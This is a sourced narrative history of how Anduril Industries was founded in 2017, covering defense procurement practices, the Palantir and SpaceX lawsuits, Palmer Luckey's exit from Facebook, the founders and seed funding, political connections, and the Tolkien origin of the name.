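# The founding and early history of Anduril Industries

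## Before 2017: why few startups sold to the Pentagon, and how Luckey met Stephens

Anduril Industries is an American company that makes weapons, surveillance systems and the software that connects them. Palmer Luckey, Trae Stephens, Brian Schimpf, Matt Grimm and Joe Chen founded it in 2017. It took in more than $2 billion in 2025, and investors valued it at $61 billion in May 2026, according to *Anduril’s Trae Stephens says defense tech is headed for a shakeout* (Lazarus, 2026). Ten years earlier, most venture capitalists, who buy shares in young private companies hoping a few will grow enormously, would have declined to invest in such a company. Much of their reluctance came from how the Pentagon buys things.

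### How the Pentagon buys a weapon

In a large weapons purchase, the Army, Navy or Air Force usually decides what it needs and writes detailed requirements, such as range, weight and reliability. Companies bid, and the winner spends years developing the product at the government's expense. Most winners are prime contractors, companies such as Lockheed Martin that hold the main contract and hire others to supply parts. A company with a finished product can do badly in such a contest because the service is looking for a developer.

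The contract also determines who pays when the work costs more than expected. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the company's allowable costs and adds a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, the company gets an agreed sum and bears any overrun. Suppose both sides expect a new radar to cost $100 million to develop and agree on a fee of $8 million. If the work costs $130 million, the government pays $138 million under a cost-plus contract with a fixed fee, and the company still collects its $8 million. Under a fixed-price contract for $108 million, the company would lose $22 million.

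Anduril's founders have criticized cost-plus contracts ever since they started the company. In George and Schimpf (2025), *How AI Is Changing Warfare with Brian Schimpf, CEO of Anduril*, Schimpf tells the investor David George that a contractor earns more when a program costs more, takes longer and works less reliably. He overstates the problem by describing the fee as a percentage of costs. Federal law forbids fees that rise automatically with spending, and in the radar example the overrun cuts the fee from 8 percent of costs to about 6. But cost-plus contracts do have a real weakness, because the company loses little by going over budget, and a program with a larger expected cost supports a larger fee from the start. Schimpf also cites Boeing's troubled Starliner capsule as a product of cost-plus habits, but NASA bought Starliner at a fixed price, so the example shows at most that a company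 used to one kind of contract may struggle with another.

Cost-plus contracts are also useful for projects such as a radically new aircraft, whose cost nobody knows in advance. A company that had to name a price would either refuse or pad it heavily. Schimpf himself traces the arrangement to the Second World War, when the government needed factories to switch quickly to military work.

### Why investors and engineers stayed away

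A venture fund typically has about ten years to invest its money and return the proceeds to its backers. Schimpf says the F-35 fighter took 25 years to get from first concept to service. Few startups would attempt anything that size, but even modest military sales could take several years to close. Sacra's *The biggest mistake defense startups make*, a discussion with the early Anduril investor Ross Fubini and the early employee Scott Sanders, says investors around 2017 thought defense "uninvestable" because sales were slow, the business relied on hardware, and there was no recurring revenue. A software subscriber pays again each year, but an order for radars ends once they are delivered.

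Defense startups also had only one big customer, the Pentagon. A startup that sells accounting software can lose a sale and try another firm, but one that makes missile-warning radars may not survive if the Pentagon turns it down. The prime contractors had been building relationships there for decades. *Anduril Industries*, a memo by Harrison and Maini from the research arm of an investment firm, puts the established primes' lobbying at $2.5 billion over twenty years.

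Schimpf guesses that selling to the government is perhaps 30 percent harder than selling to a bank or an oil company, and certainly not five times harder. But he was speaking after seven years of fairly successful selling, with lobbyists on the payroll. A founder with a prototype and a year's cash might have given a higher figure.

The evidence about engineers is thinner, and much of it comes from later recollections. An early communications adviser to Anduril, writing in Pirate Wires (2024), recalls that young progressives were overwhelmingly hostile to the military and that many tech workers, investors and reporters wanted nothing to do with the company. Stephens, in Sourcery's *Trae Stephens on Anduril's Origins, Palantir DNA, Just War Theory*, calls the Anduril of 2017 "kind of the pariah of Silicon Valley". Renbarger (2024), in *The Investor Who Called Defense Tech’s Big Moment*, links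 this attitude to Google employees who resisted military work. The best-known protest at Google, over a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, may have expressed an older feeling, but it came in 2018, too late to have deterred anyone in 2015.

Stephens gave a less political explanation at the time. In *Founders Fund Partner Talks Privacy, Facebook, and His Time* (Marinova, 2018), he said that the Cold War had drawn the country's best engineers into national security work, and that they more or less stopped entering the field when it ended.

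In the mid-2010s very few venture-backed startups relied on the military as a main customer, but accounts of Anduril often overstate this by saying that Silicon Valley simply "didn't do government". Lockheed built submarine-launched missiles and spy satellites in Sunnyvale, and Fairchild Semiconductor, the ancestor of Intel and many other chip makers, sold early transistors for the Minuteman missile. The Pentagon and Silicon Valley were still talking when Luckey and Stephens met. In 2015 the Pentagon, worried by how few startups relied on its business, opened an outreach office in Mountain View, the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, to find companies that did not normally sell to it.

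### Palantir and SpaceX go to court

Stephens cited Palantir and SpaceX as evidence that a young company could succeed with the government. Both had very rich founders who could wait out slow sales and pay for lawyers, and both sued the armed service they wanted to sell to.

SpaceX wanted to launch military satellites. United Launch Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin, had held a monopoly on national security launches since 2006, according to Fortune (2015). In 2013 the Air Force agreed to buy 36 more rocket cores from the alliance without a competition. SpaceX sued in April 2014, and its founder, Elon Musk, said the alliance charged four times as much as SpaceX would, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *SpaceX Drops Lawsuit Against Air Force*. The alliance defended itself by citing its record of reliability. The Air Force also had a practical argument, since it had not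 yet certified SpaceX's Falcon 9 to carry such satellites.

Defense One (2015) reported that the judge sent the parties to mediation in July 2014 and refused to dismiss the case in early January 2015. SpaceX dropped the suit later that month. In a joint statement quoted in WHYY's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX drops lawsuit against Air Force*, the company and the Air Force said their agreement "improves the competitive landscape". No court decided whether the 2013 purchase was lawful, so the case set no precedent for later startups. SpaceX still got into the market. The Air Force certified the company in May 2015, according to Physics Today's *SpaceX receives certification for US military satellite launches* (2015). By November, SpaceX was the only certified competitor for a GPS satellite launch because the alliance had declined to bid.

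Palantir's case produced a rule. The company, which the investor Peter Thiel co-founded and where Stephens, Schimpf and Grimm all worked, sells software that lets an analyst search data from many separate databases in one place. The Army had its own system for combining intelligence, the Distributed Common Ground System, and by 2014 it wanted a new version. In July of that year MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, finished a study for the Army that recommended starting from commercial products and building on them. A second Army analysis, a year later, also favored a mix of commercial software and custom additions.

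The officials running the purchase chose custom development instead. In their first request for information, they asked companies about their experience managing big software projects. Palantir replied that the Army could buy the core of the system ready-made, and proposed a fixed price. In its July 2015 market research report, the Army faulted Palantir for offering no examples of relevant development work and concluded, with almost no analysis, that the new version "cannot be procured as a commercial product". That December, the Army invited bids for a single company to design and build the system, with the initial work paid on a cost-reimbursement basis.

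Palantir complained first to the Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog that hears disputes over federal bids, and lost there in May 2016. It sued the next month. Its argument rested on the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994, which, as GAO had explained in its own decision, lets agencies buy commercial products on terms closer to those of an ordinary market. The act also imposes a duty. An agency must research the market before it asks for bids, and must then use the results to determine whether a commercial product

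- already meets its requirements,
- could meet them after modification, or
- could meet them if the agency changed the requirements to a reasonable extent.

Horn (2016) ruled in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* that the Army had never made that determination, and barred it from awarding the contract until it did. The government appealed and lost. The Federal Circuit held in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018) that the Army had repeated notice of commercial options and had dismissed them "with scant explanation".

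An agency must consider existing products, but it does not have to buy them. It may still choose custom development if it can give a court a rational explanation of why existing products would not meet its needs, and the appeals judges accepted that no rule requires it to put that determination in writing. Lawyers disagreed about how much would change. In *Palantir* (2018), the law firm Arnold & Porter said the ruling might become one of the decade's most significant procurement precedents. Schooner, in *Commercial Products and Services*, asked whether the court had raised the standard for market research or whether the fuss was "much ado about nothing".

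The ruling was also of limited use to a weapons startup, because the regulations define a commercial product as something of a type that the general public or private organizations customarily use. Palantir's software easily fits that definition because companies also license it, but a missile does not. The act gives second preference to noncommercial products that already exist, which is closer to what Anduril would later offer, but Palantir won its case on commercial products.

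The court record shows that Palantir had government customers before it sued the government, although Harrison and Maini write that it had to sue to get its first contracts. Palantir had told the Army before suing that it ran 25 deployments across every major Marine Corps command, and the government agreed in court that agencies had already bought the software. The suit opened up one large Army program. The rule Palantir relied on had been law for more than twenty years, which fits what Stephens told Marinova a few months before the appeals ruling. He said that no rule stopped the government from working with innovative companies and that the trouble was "cultural and systemic".

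### Luckey, Stephens and a retreat in British Columbia

Luckey came to defense from video games. He grew up in Long Beach, California, where his mother homeschooled him, and he dropped out of the local state university to build virtual-reality headsets. Facebook bought his company, Oculus, in 2014, when he was 21. Hoover Institution (2026) and most others give the price as $2 billion. Harrison and Maini say $2.3 billion, which matches the total including another $300 million that Facebook promised if Oculus met certain targets.

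The Oculus headset owed a great deal to smartphone makers, who had driven down the price of small, sharp screens and motion sensors. Luckey combined parts of this kind with inexpensive lenses. These lenses distort the picture, so the software first distorted it the opposite way, roughly cancelling the error and avoiding the need for costly optics. Harrison and Maini quote Luckey's later maxim for this approach: "only solve in hardware what must be solved in hardware."

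Stephens knew the customer from working in government. He grew up in rural Ohio, was in his last year of high school on September 11, 2001, studied at Georgetown, and then worked as a computational linguist at an intelligence agency. There he saw a demonstration of Palantir's software and thought it would save him about a day a week. *No Rivals* (Gabriele, 2025) recounts that he failed to interest his superiors in it, told the Palantir executive who had given the demonstration, and was offered a job. He joined in 2008, when the company had fewer than 100 employees. His title was forward deployed engineer, but he managed the sales pipeline.

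Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, told Stephens he would never let him meet Thiel, because Thiel would poach him. Stephens and Thiel met in 2012, and at the end of 2013 Stephens accepted an offer from Founders Fund, the venture firm that Thiel had co-founded and that had backed both Palantir and SpaceX. He started in 2014. Harrison and Maini say the firm assigned him to find the next Palantir or SpaceX in defense, but he also invested in other industries. The investments he picked out for Marinova four years later were in freight and mortgage software.

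In June 2014 Luckey attended a Founders Fund retreat on Sonora Island in British Columbia. According to Harrison and Maini, he and Stephens discovered a shared interest in military technology there and began to fantasize about what they might build, with Stark Industries, the weapons company in the *Iron Man* comics, as the model. Neither was free to do much about it, since Luckey had just sold his company and Stephens was about six months into a new job.

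Stephens kept looking for someone else's company to fund. He heard 504 pitches of all kinds in his first year, and Gabriele reports that he met more than a hundred defense startups over the whole search without finding one that he thought had the right approach. Lazarus says the search lasted three years and Harrison and Maini say two; they may differ only in whether they stop counting in 2016 or at Anduril's founding. Stephens had concluded that the country needed a new prime contractor able to compete directly with Lockheed and Raytheon, so a startup with one good sensor or one clever drone would not meet his standard, however well it was doing. His failure to find a company is therefore only weak evidence that nobody was building useful things for the military.

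By 2016 Stephens and Luckey were talking about starting the company themselves. Schimpf recalls that he, Stephens and Grimm, good friends from Palantir, had already been discussing a "next generation defense company", and that Luckey wanted the same thing. But Luckey still worked for Facebook, and they put off the plan until he left in March 2017.

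## September 2016 to March 2017: Palmer Luckey's exit from Facebook

Facebook fired Luckey in March 2017, six months after a news site reported that he had given about $10,000 to a group supporting Donald Trump. The company denies that his political views were the reason.

### A donation and a billboard

On September 22, less than seven weeks before the presidential election, The Daily Beast reported that Luckey was secretly funding Nimble America, a new nonprofit that had introduced itself that week on a pro-Trump Reddit forum. The group called itself "dedicated to shitposting in real life", according to The Hill's *Facebook VR founder secretly backed pro-Trump group*. Shitposting means posting crude or provocative messages to annoy people. Luckey discussed his involvement with the reporters and told them, "I've got plenty of money" (Fortune, 2016).

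Nimble America's one visible achievement was a billboard near Pittsburgh. It showed a cartoonish image of Hillary Clinton's face and the words "Too Big to Jail", according to FOX Business' *Oculus Founder Bankrolling Anti-Clinton Memes*. Luckey's money probably did not pay for it. Blake Harris, who was writing a book about virtual reality, says in UploadVR's *This is How Fake News Happens* that the billboard was already up when Luckey donated just under $10,000. The group wanted the money for more billboards in contested states.

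Other outlets soon went further than the Daily Beast. Ars Technica said in a headline that buyers of the Oculus Rift headset were funding "racist meme wars". Harris, who is sympathetic to Luckey, found no evidence that Nimble America had promoted racism or had made or spread any memes online. This conflicts with Fortune's summary of the Daily Beast interview, which said that Luckey had helped the group create memes. Morris (2016), in *As Palmer Luckey Backtracks, Developers Turn on Oculus Rift*, accepted the group's description of itself and argued that Luckey had knowingly paid to degrade American political debate.

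Within an hour, Scruta Games became the first game developer to say it would cancel Oculus support for its games until Luckey stepped down. Tomorrow Today Labs also withdrew support, and Polytron dropped plans for an Oculus version of its game *SuperHyperCube*. These were small studios, but a new headset needs games, and the Rift had been on sale for only six months. By the following March, analysts estimated that the Rift had sold fewer units than its rivals from HTC and Sony.

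On September 23 Luckey apologized in a Facebook post. He said he had given Nimble America $10,000 because he liked its ideas for reaching young voters with billboards. He also said he was a libertarian and planned to vote for Gary Johnson, the Libertarian candidate. He denied writing the Reddit posts signed "NimbleRichMan", which the Daily Beast had attributed to him.

The next day Ben Collins, one of the two Daily Beast reporters, published screenshots of what appeared to be Luckey's emails to the other. Farber (2016), in *Oculus Co-Founder Palmer Luckey Denies He Supports Donald Trump’s Campaign*, quotes one of them as saying, "I made the post, just not the account." When the reporter asked whether someone else had posted on Luckey's behalf, the sender replied that he had posted the text himself. If the emails are genuine, Luckey's public denial was false for at least one post.

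### Six months out of sight

Luckey then almost vanished from public view. He had been prominent at the first two Oculus developer conferences, but two weeks after his apology he missed the third, where Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took the stage. Jason Rubin, an Oculus vice president, said Luckey stayed away because he "did not want to be a distraction", according to UploadVR's *Oculus Co-Founder and Rift Creator Palmer Luckey Departs Facebook*. That may not be the full explanation, since Facebook put him on leave at some point before firing him.

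Luckey reappeared in January 2017 in a Dallas courtroom, where the video game company ZeniMax was suing Oculus and Facebook for $4 billion. ZeniMax alleged that John Carmack, a programmer who had left the company to become Oculus's chief technology officer, had taken trade secrets with him, and that Oculus had used them to build the Rift.

On February 1 the jury rejected the trade-secrets claim but found that Luckey had broken a non-disclosure agreement with ZeniMax and that Oculus had infringed ZeniMax's copyright. It awarded ZeniMax $500 million. Luckey was to pay $50 million of this and his co-founder Brendan Iribe $150 million, according to *Oculus co-founder Palmer Luckey gone from Facebook* (AFP, 2017). The judge threw out both personal awards in 2018, so the verdict did not reduce the fortune Luckey took to Anduril.

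On March 30, 2017, Facebook confirmed that Luckey was leaving. His last day was March 31. The company said in a statement that he would be "dearly missed", but its representatives declined to say whether he was leaving voluntarily.

### Why Facebook fired him

Zuckerberg had to address Luckey's exit when he testified to the Senate about data privacy on April 10, 2018.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas first asked Mark Zuckerberg whether he had ever made hiring or firing decisions based on politics, and Zuckerberg said no. Cruz then asked, "Why was Palmer Luckey fired?" Zuckerberg called that a personnel matter. When Cruz pressed him, he answered, "I can commit that it was not because of a political view," according to the transcript in TIME.

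That November, *Why did Facebook fire a top executive?* (Grind and Hagey, 2018), a Wall Street Journal article based on internal emails and unnamed sources, gave a different account. It reported that Facebook had put Luckey on leave and then fired him, and that in the fall of 2016 executives including Zuckerberg had pressed him to publicly support Johnson, although he had supported Trump for years. Some of the emails, sent by Facebook's deputy general counsel to Luckey's lawyer, indicated that Zuckerberg himself had drafted the apology, according to Quartz's summary of the article.

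Luckey hired an employment lawyer and negotiated an exit package worth at least $100 million. Engadget reported that the lawyer argued Facebook had broken California law by pushing Luckey to support a candidate and by punishing him for political activity. California forbids employers to use the threat of dismissal to steer their employees' politics, but no court ruled on Luckey's claim. The size of the package is limited evidence of the claim's strength, because much of the money was stock and bonuses that Facebook paid early.

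Facebook replied that it could say "unequivocally" that Luckey's views had not caused his departure. It acknowledged discussing Johnson with him but called this a small part of a longer exchange about the statement. It said that any mention of politics was up to Luckey and denied pressing him to say anything untrue. It did not say that he had resigned, and Luckey had told an audience a month earlier that "it wasn't my choice to leave". It is therefore well established that he left involuntarily and that Facebook was involved in a statement about how he would vote, but the motive for his removal is harder to determine.

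Some of the Journal's sources at Facebook said the bigger problems were Luckey's lack of openness and his shrinking role in the business. The emails about the Reddit post support the first complaint. But Luckey's denial appeared in the statement that Zuckerberg had apparently drafted. The published emails do not show whether Luckey misled his bosses about the post or whether they knew and let the denial stand.

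Luckey's role at Facebook is also disputed. In a 2026 interview with the Hoover Institution, he said he had spent several years running the company's virtual-reality division. Vanian (2017), in *Outspoken Oculus Co-Founder Palmer Luckey Is Leaving Facebook*, described him as more of an ambassador who did not steer the division's direction. If Vanian is right, the scandal would have made it harder for Luckey to do his job, since an ambassador can do little with developers who are boycotting him. His shrinking role would then be partly a consequence of the donation.

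The ZeniMax verdict came two months before Luckey's exit and cannot have helped him, but it is a weak explanation by itself. The jury had awarded three times as much against Iribe, who was still running Oculus's PC business when Luckey left.

Carmack offered another explanation in April 2024, in a public argument on X that UploadVR (2024) reproduced. He had not been in the meetings, but he believed that Facebook had fired Luckey in response to "hysterical internal employee pressure" and doubted that Zuckerberg had a strong personal view. This is a guess by a friendly colleague, but it fits the evidence better than the alternatives. It would also make Zuckerberg's answer to Cruz literally true, because Facebook could have fired Luckey over the uproar his donation caused without Zuckerberg caring which candidate the money helped. The distinction probably matters little to Luckey, since there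 would have been no uproar without the donation.

### Luckey and Meta make up

Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer of Meta (formerly Facebook), also joined the argument on X. In 2018 he had called claims that Luckey lost his job over conservative beliefs "false", according to FOX Business' *Facebook denies firing Trump-supporting executive*. Now he said he had defended Luckey inside the company. Luckey in effect called him "not credible", accused him of laundering other people's lies, and said Facebook had rejected his original statement in 2016 because it criticized Clinton. Luckey offered to make everything public. Bosworth said that was not his decision and conceded he was relying on "secondhand information".

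Bosworth apologized within six months. Zuckerberg had given a warm statement about Luckey to Tablet magazine, which was profiling him, and then invited him to try Meta's prototype augmented-reality glasses. Bosworth wrote publicly that the profile had led him to look into the events of 2016 and 2017, and that "I was misinformed but that's no excuse", according to UploadVR's *Meta CTO Publicly Apologizes To Palmer Luckey As Zuckerberg Praises Him*. Road to VR's *Meta’s Head of XR Apologizes to Oculus Founder Regarding His Ousting* includes the same text and Luckey's reply that those responsible for his ouster had since left.

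The apology makes Bosworth's earlier denials much less credible. It falls short of an admission by Meta, because Bosworth did not specify what he had got wrong and had not worked on Oculus at the time. Zuckerberg told Tablet only that he was sad when Luckey's time at the company ended.

Luckey's later accounts are more sweeping. In *Oculus founder Palmer Luckey is back, revolutionizing warfare* (Mathews, 2024), he said he regretted letting other people "dictate my press strategy" and not fighting coverage that was "completely fabricated". Harris's research supports him against the charge that he funded racism. But Luckey did give the money, as he confirmed at the time, and he still has to explain the emails about the Reddit post.

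On May 29, 2025, Anduril and Meta announced they would build virtual- and augmented-reality equipment for the US military, including a helmet, as Bloomberg's *Meta Teams Up With Anduril to Make AI-Powered Military Products* (2025) reported. Three months earlier, Anduril had said it was taking over the Army's troubled headset program from Microsoft. Luckey traces the partnership to Zuckerberg's statement in Tablet. In Road to VR's *What We Know So Far About Anduril’s ‘Eagle Eye’ Military XR Headset* (2025), he says that Anduril will supply the jointly developed technology to the military and Meta can use it in consumer products. Fortune (2025) adds that the deal puts Meta in a better position to sell its AI models to the military. Both men now have a business reason to be gracious about 2017, so their statements since the reconciliation are weaker evidence of what happened then.

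### What the exit gave Anduril

The firing freed Luckey to work full time on the company he and Stephens had put off. He could invest his own money from the Oculus sale and the exit package, and he did not need a salary.

The firing may also have given Luckey a motive for founding Anduril. When the Hoover Institution's interviewer asked why he had started the company, Luckey talked about working as a teenager in an Army-funded lab that used virtual reality to treat veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder, and about a "national divorce" between the technology industry and national security. He did not mention the firing. Two years earlier, he had given Mathews a more personal reason: "I wanted to prove that I wasn't a one-hit wonder."

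The scandal also put some people off working with Luckey, because they believed he was a racist. In *How Palmer Luckey Got Fired For Making a $9,000 Donation*, an episode of The Logan Bartlett Show, Luckey said that speaking openly about his exit had removed obstacles to founding Anduril. The dates do not fit this account well, because Grind and Hagey wrote in November 2018, when Anduril was more than a year old, that neither he nor Facebook had ever said why he left. His openness may have helped with later hiring and fundraising.

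Luckey told Mathews that the firing had deeply influenced how he approaches business and people. Before dealing with any person or company, he now asks what the worst outcome could be, and he generally expects the other side to try to cheat him.

Luckey's history with Facebook also affected what Anduril built first. He wanted to make a military headset from the beginning, and the idea was in the 2017 pitch to investors. They feared it would become a "pissing contest with Facebook" and urged him to choose whatever mattered most to the country. He put the headset aside and worked on other products, starting with border surveillance towers.

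## April to June 2017: the founders, the money and the name

Luckey contacted Stephens on his first day out of Facebook and said he was ready to build the company they had imagined in British Columbia, according to Harrison and Maini. The company was legally formed about three weeks later. Luckey paid its first bills himself, and Founders Fund then led its seed round, the first formal sale of shares to investors.

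### Five founders

Stephens and Luckey each recruited someone they had worked with. Stephens chose Matt Grimm, whom he considered "the best person I know at starting a company". Grimm had consulted for the Defense Department at Booz Allen Hamilton before he joined Palantir, according to LittleSis, a database of ties among powerful people. Gabriele says Grimm and Stephens met on the day Stephens interviewed for a job at Palantir. Luckey brought in Joe Chen, an Oculus engineer who had been a paratrooper in the Army National Guard. Chen was the only founder who had served in the armed forces.

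On April 7, a week after Luckey's last day at Facebook, the four of them invited about half a dozen possible recruits to his house, fed them Chick-fil-A and pitched a real-life Stark Industries. Harrison and Maini say that everyone who came joined the company. They call the meal a lunch, though others remember it as a dinner.

Accounts differ on whether Brian Schimpf was at the meal. Harrison and Maini list him among the guests. Steven Levy's 2018 Wired article has him joining the company later, after Luckey, Stephens and Grimm pitched it to directors at Palantir. "Directors" probably means senior staff, since Schimpf was Palantir's director of engineering. Both accounts could be right if Schimpf came to the meal and decided to join afterwards. Harrison and Maini wrongly put Luckey's firing in 2016, so their order of events is not especially reliable.

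Schimpf took some persuading. He had gone to Palantir straight from Cornell and spent a decade there, and its success had made his reputation. Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Inside Anduril* that Grimm told Schimpf the others had all agreed to defer to him, and added, "This is your company." Luckey says there were never any other candidates for chief executive. These are friendly recollections from nine years later, but all the founders except Schimpf agree that they settled on him early.

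Stephens says they needed an engineer in charge because "engineers want to work for brilliant engineers". This mattered a good deal because Anduril was trying to hire people who had mostly avoided military work. Choosing Schimpf also meant that the chief executive was not Luckey, who was at the center of the Nimble America scandal. Schimpf is a Democrat who later raised money for Joe Biden, which Luckey likes to mention when people describe Anduril as a Trump supporter's company.

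Grimm became chief operating officer. Stephens became chairman and kept his job at Founders Fund, where he was still working in June 2026, according to Lazarus. Luckey was the best-known founder and the source of the first product idea, but he did not run the company. Sourcery's *Full Anduril R&D Tour* describes how four of the founders now divide the work:

- Schimpf sets strategy and judges which government programs to pursue.
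- Luckey comes up with new products and is the company's main public figure.
- Grimm runs facilities, security, supply chains and production.
- Stephens handles investors, marketing and design.

The founders cannot have divided the work so neatly in 2017, when Schimpf was writing code in a trailer in the California desert. Chen's part in those first months is the least documented of the five.

The founders from Palantir knew how to sell software to the government, and the founders from Oculus knew how to build hardware from cheap parts. None of the five came from a company that made weapons. *The Story of Anduril* (2025), by General Catalyst, one of the first investors, presents this mix of backgrounds as a reason for backing them. It says that Schimpf, Stephens and Grimm had spent their careers at Palantir, but Stephens had also worked for an intelligence agency and Grimm for Booz Allen.

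### April 20 or June?

The founders incorporated Anduril in Delaware on April 20, 2017. GovChime's *ANDURIL INDUSTRIES, INC. (CA)*, which reproduces the company's registration as a federal contractor, gives that date as the start of the business, and Zawya's company profile, *ANDURIL INDUSTRIES INC*, gives it as the date of incorporation.

An anonymous dossier, Ithildin's *Anduril Industries LLC*, also gives the state filing number, 6386483. The dossier wrongly calls Luckey the chief executive, and one entry wrongly puts the founding in September. But its incorporation date matches the contractor registration, and anyone can look up the file number in Delaware's corporate register.

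Other accounts give the date as June. Garfinkle writes that Anduril "launched" that month, and some reference works also date the incorporation to June. June makes sense as a launch date, since the press first reported on the company then and its executives approached the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) about the border, but the corporation was already more than a month old.

Harrison and Maini also say that Anduril hired lobbyists in its first week and was meeting officials and members of Congress within five days. The lobbying claim is doubtful. A U.S. Senate lobbying record lists the company as a client from September 1, 2017, and Ithildin names the firm as Invariant, run by the Washington lobbyist Heather Podesta. Federal law generally gives lobbyists 45 days to register after a client hires them, so a firm hired in April should have appeared in the records by mid-June. The founders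 may have taken informal advice before September, or the story may have been exaggerated. The claim about meetings is more believable, because Luckey met a member of Trump's cabinet in April.

### Luckey's money, then Founders Fund's

The New York Times revealed the company in early June 2017. Luckey was financing it himself "for now", according to the full article, reposted by VRROOM as *Oculus Founder Works On A Virtual Border Wall*. He had a warehouse in Southern California and a handful of employees, including Christopher Dycus, Oculus's first employee. The article did not give the amount Luckey had put in, but he could afford a great deal. He had testified in January that he stood to receive hundreds of millions of dollars from the sale of Oculus, and he also had his exit package from Facebook.

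Three people familiar with the plan told the newspaper that Thiel's investment fund intended to support the company. *Plotting a comeback with a virtual border* (Wingfield, 2017), a shorter version of the same article, also reports this. The full version adds that Founders Fund saw the venture as a company like Palantir. A spokeswoman for the firm declined to comment.

Founders Fund then led a seed round of $17.5 million, many times the size of an ordinary one, and its partner Brian Singerman was in charge of the deal. *Secretive Defense Tech Startup Anduril Reaches Unicorn Status* (Marinova, 2019) reports that Anduril had raised $58.5 million in total before its September 2019 round, so the seed round made up about 30 percent of that. Anduril needed more cash than a company writing an app because it meant to build hardware before it had orders, and it was selling to a customer known for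 taking years to decide.

Founders Fund was investing in a company that Stephens, one of its own partners, had co-founded. Stephens had an interest on both sides of the deal, since a lower share price in a seed round favors the fund and its investors over the founders. Putting another partner, Singerman, in charge of the deal reduced this conflict but did not remove it, because the two men were colleagues. They had met in 2013, when Founders Fund was considering hiring Stephens, and Singerman had suggested the heavy schedule of pitches in Stephens's first year.

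General Catalyst, a venture firm that employed none of Anduril's founders, also bought shares in the round. Its participation is some evidence that the terms were reasonable, although the lead investor normally negotiates the price and the others accept it. Hemant Taneja, who led General Catalyst's investment, says that the founders' ambition attracted the firm and that it was not certain they would win. He said this when Anduril was worth $30.5 billion and he could easily have claimed more foresight.

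Gabriele writes that Founders Fund "functionally incubated" Anduril. In an incubation, a venture firm thinks of a business and then hires people to run it. Stephens's part of the story fits that description fairly well, because he decided that the country needed a new prime contractor, failed to find one to fund, and helped recruit a chief executive. But the idea did not come entirely from Founders Fund. Luckey supplied the first product idea and the first money, and Schimpf, Stephens and Grimm had been discussing a defense company as friends. Founders Fund still had a large role, as the first outside investor and, by 2025, the largest outside shareholder.

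### Thiel, Trump and the border

Thiel was one of the few prominent people in Silicon Valley to publicly support Trump in 2016. He joined the presidential transition after the election and brought in Stephens to work on the Defense Department. LittleSis lists Stephens as a member of an agency landing team, a small group that a president-elect sends into a department before the inauguration to learn about its work. Ithildin says he led the Defense transition, but "member" is the safer description.

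Stephens was already considering a defense company. Landing teams can question officials about programs, budgets and problems, and they can influence who gets senior jobs. A future contractor could use this knowledge, which competitors would lack, to decide what to build and whom to approach. Thiel also had an interest, because his firm had backed Palantir and SpaceX, which both sold to the military.

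Stephens had no stake in Anduril while he worked on the transition, which ended in January 2017. Luckey was still a Facebook employee then, and the founders did not incorporate the company until April. This timing rebuts the charge that Stephens was steering business to a company he owned, but it is a weaker defense against the concern about inside knowledge, which would have stayed useful well after April.

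Luckey gave $100,000 to Trump's inauguration through one of his companies, according to Federal Election Commission records cited in the article that VRROOM reposted. In April he held a fundraiser in California for Ted Cruz, a senator from Texas, the state with the longest border with Mexico. A year later, Cruz questioned Zuckerberg about Luckey's firing. According to a single anonymous person familiar with the meeting, Luckey also talked to Steve Bannon, Trump's chief strategist, about using sensors on the border. The White House did not respond when the newspaper asked about the conversation.

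The April meeting with Ryan Zinke, the interior secretary, is better documented because it appears in the department's visitor logs. Zinke's spokeswoman said that he had listened to Luckey very briefly and referred him to DHS, and that "there was no action after the meeting". DHS became Anduril's first customer.

No public evidence shows that any of these ties won Anduril a contract. Its executives approached a DHS office in California in June, officials there introduced them to the border agency, and the company had to demonstrate a working tower that September. Zinke's referral may have made the approach easier. Luckey clearly had unusual access, since few people can get a cabinet secretary to listen to them when their company is a few days old or does not exist yet.

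Later spending also suggests that Anduril did not depend on Trump. The government committed about $97 million to the company in fiscal 2019 and 2020 combined, according to GovChime, whose figures leave out the earliest border tests. It committed nearly $1.1 billion in fiscal 2022 through 2024, all under Biden. Anduril had many more products to sell by then, so the comparison cannot show whether connections helped it get started, but it does make it hard to argue that political favor explains most of the company's growth. Anduril also sought friends in both parties. Garfinkle says that Schimpf now generally deals with the Democrats in Washington and Luckey with the Republicans.

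### The sword

Andúril is the sword of Aragorn, the exiled king in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. It was originally called Narsil and belonged to King Elendil, and it broke beneath him when he died fighting Sauron, the dark lord, in an earlier age. Elendil's son Isildur used the broken sword to cut the ring of power from Sauron's hand. Elves reforge it for Aragorn before he sets out to war, and he renames it Andúril, which means Flame of the West.

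Gizmodo Australia could only presume the connection when the company put up a website later in 2017, but another source for the name seems unlikely. The name suited the founders' pitch. They believed that American military technology had decayed since the Cold War and that they could restore it, and many people also call the United States and its allies "the West".

Luckey's taste probably mattered as much as the symbolism. He had already named several of his property-holding companies after things in the video game *Chrono Trigger*, including Black Omen and Fiendlord's Keep. He later co-founded a bank called Erebor, named after the mountain in *The Hobbit*.

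Other companies linked to Thiel also had names from Tolkien. Palantir is named after the seeing stones that characters in the book use to watch distant events. Thiel's investment firms include Mithril Capital, named after a light and very strong metal, and Valar Ventures, named after the godlike powers who shape Tolkien's world. He has also used the name Rivendell, the elves' refuge, for a holding company. To anyone who knew these names, "Anduril" would have suggested a Thiel company.

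The obvious objection to the name is that Tolkien would have hated its use by an arms company. He fought at the Somme in 1916 and distrusted industrial warfare for the rest of his life. In January 1945 he wrote to his son Christopher, then serving in the Royal Air Force, that the war would leave "only one thing triumphant: the Machines". The character in *The Lord of the Rings* who most resembles an arms manufacturer is the corrupted wizard Saruman, who cuts down a forest to feed his forges and equips an army for conquest. The seeing stones are also dangerous, because Sauron has one and uses it to deceive people who look into the others.

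But Tolkien was not a pacifist. His heroes fight a war they did not choose but would have been wrong to refuse. One of them, Faramir, says of the sword, the arrow and the warrior, "I love only that which they defend." Stephens talks about weapons in a similar way, and often cites the Christian doctrine of just war, which permits force for a good cause and within limits. On this reading, a defense company can fairly borrow the name of a sword that a rightful king carries against an invader.

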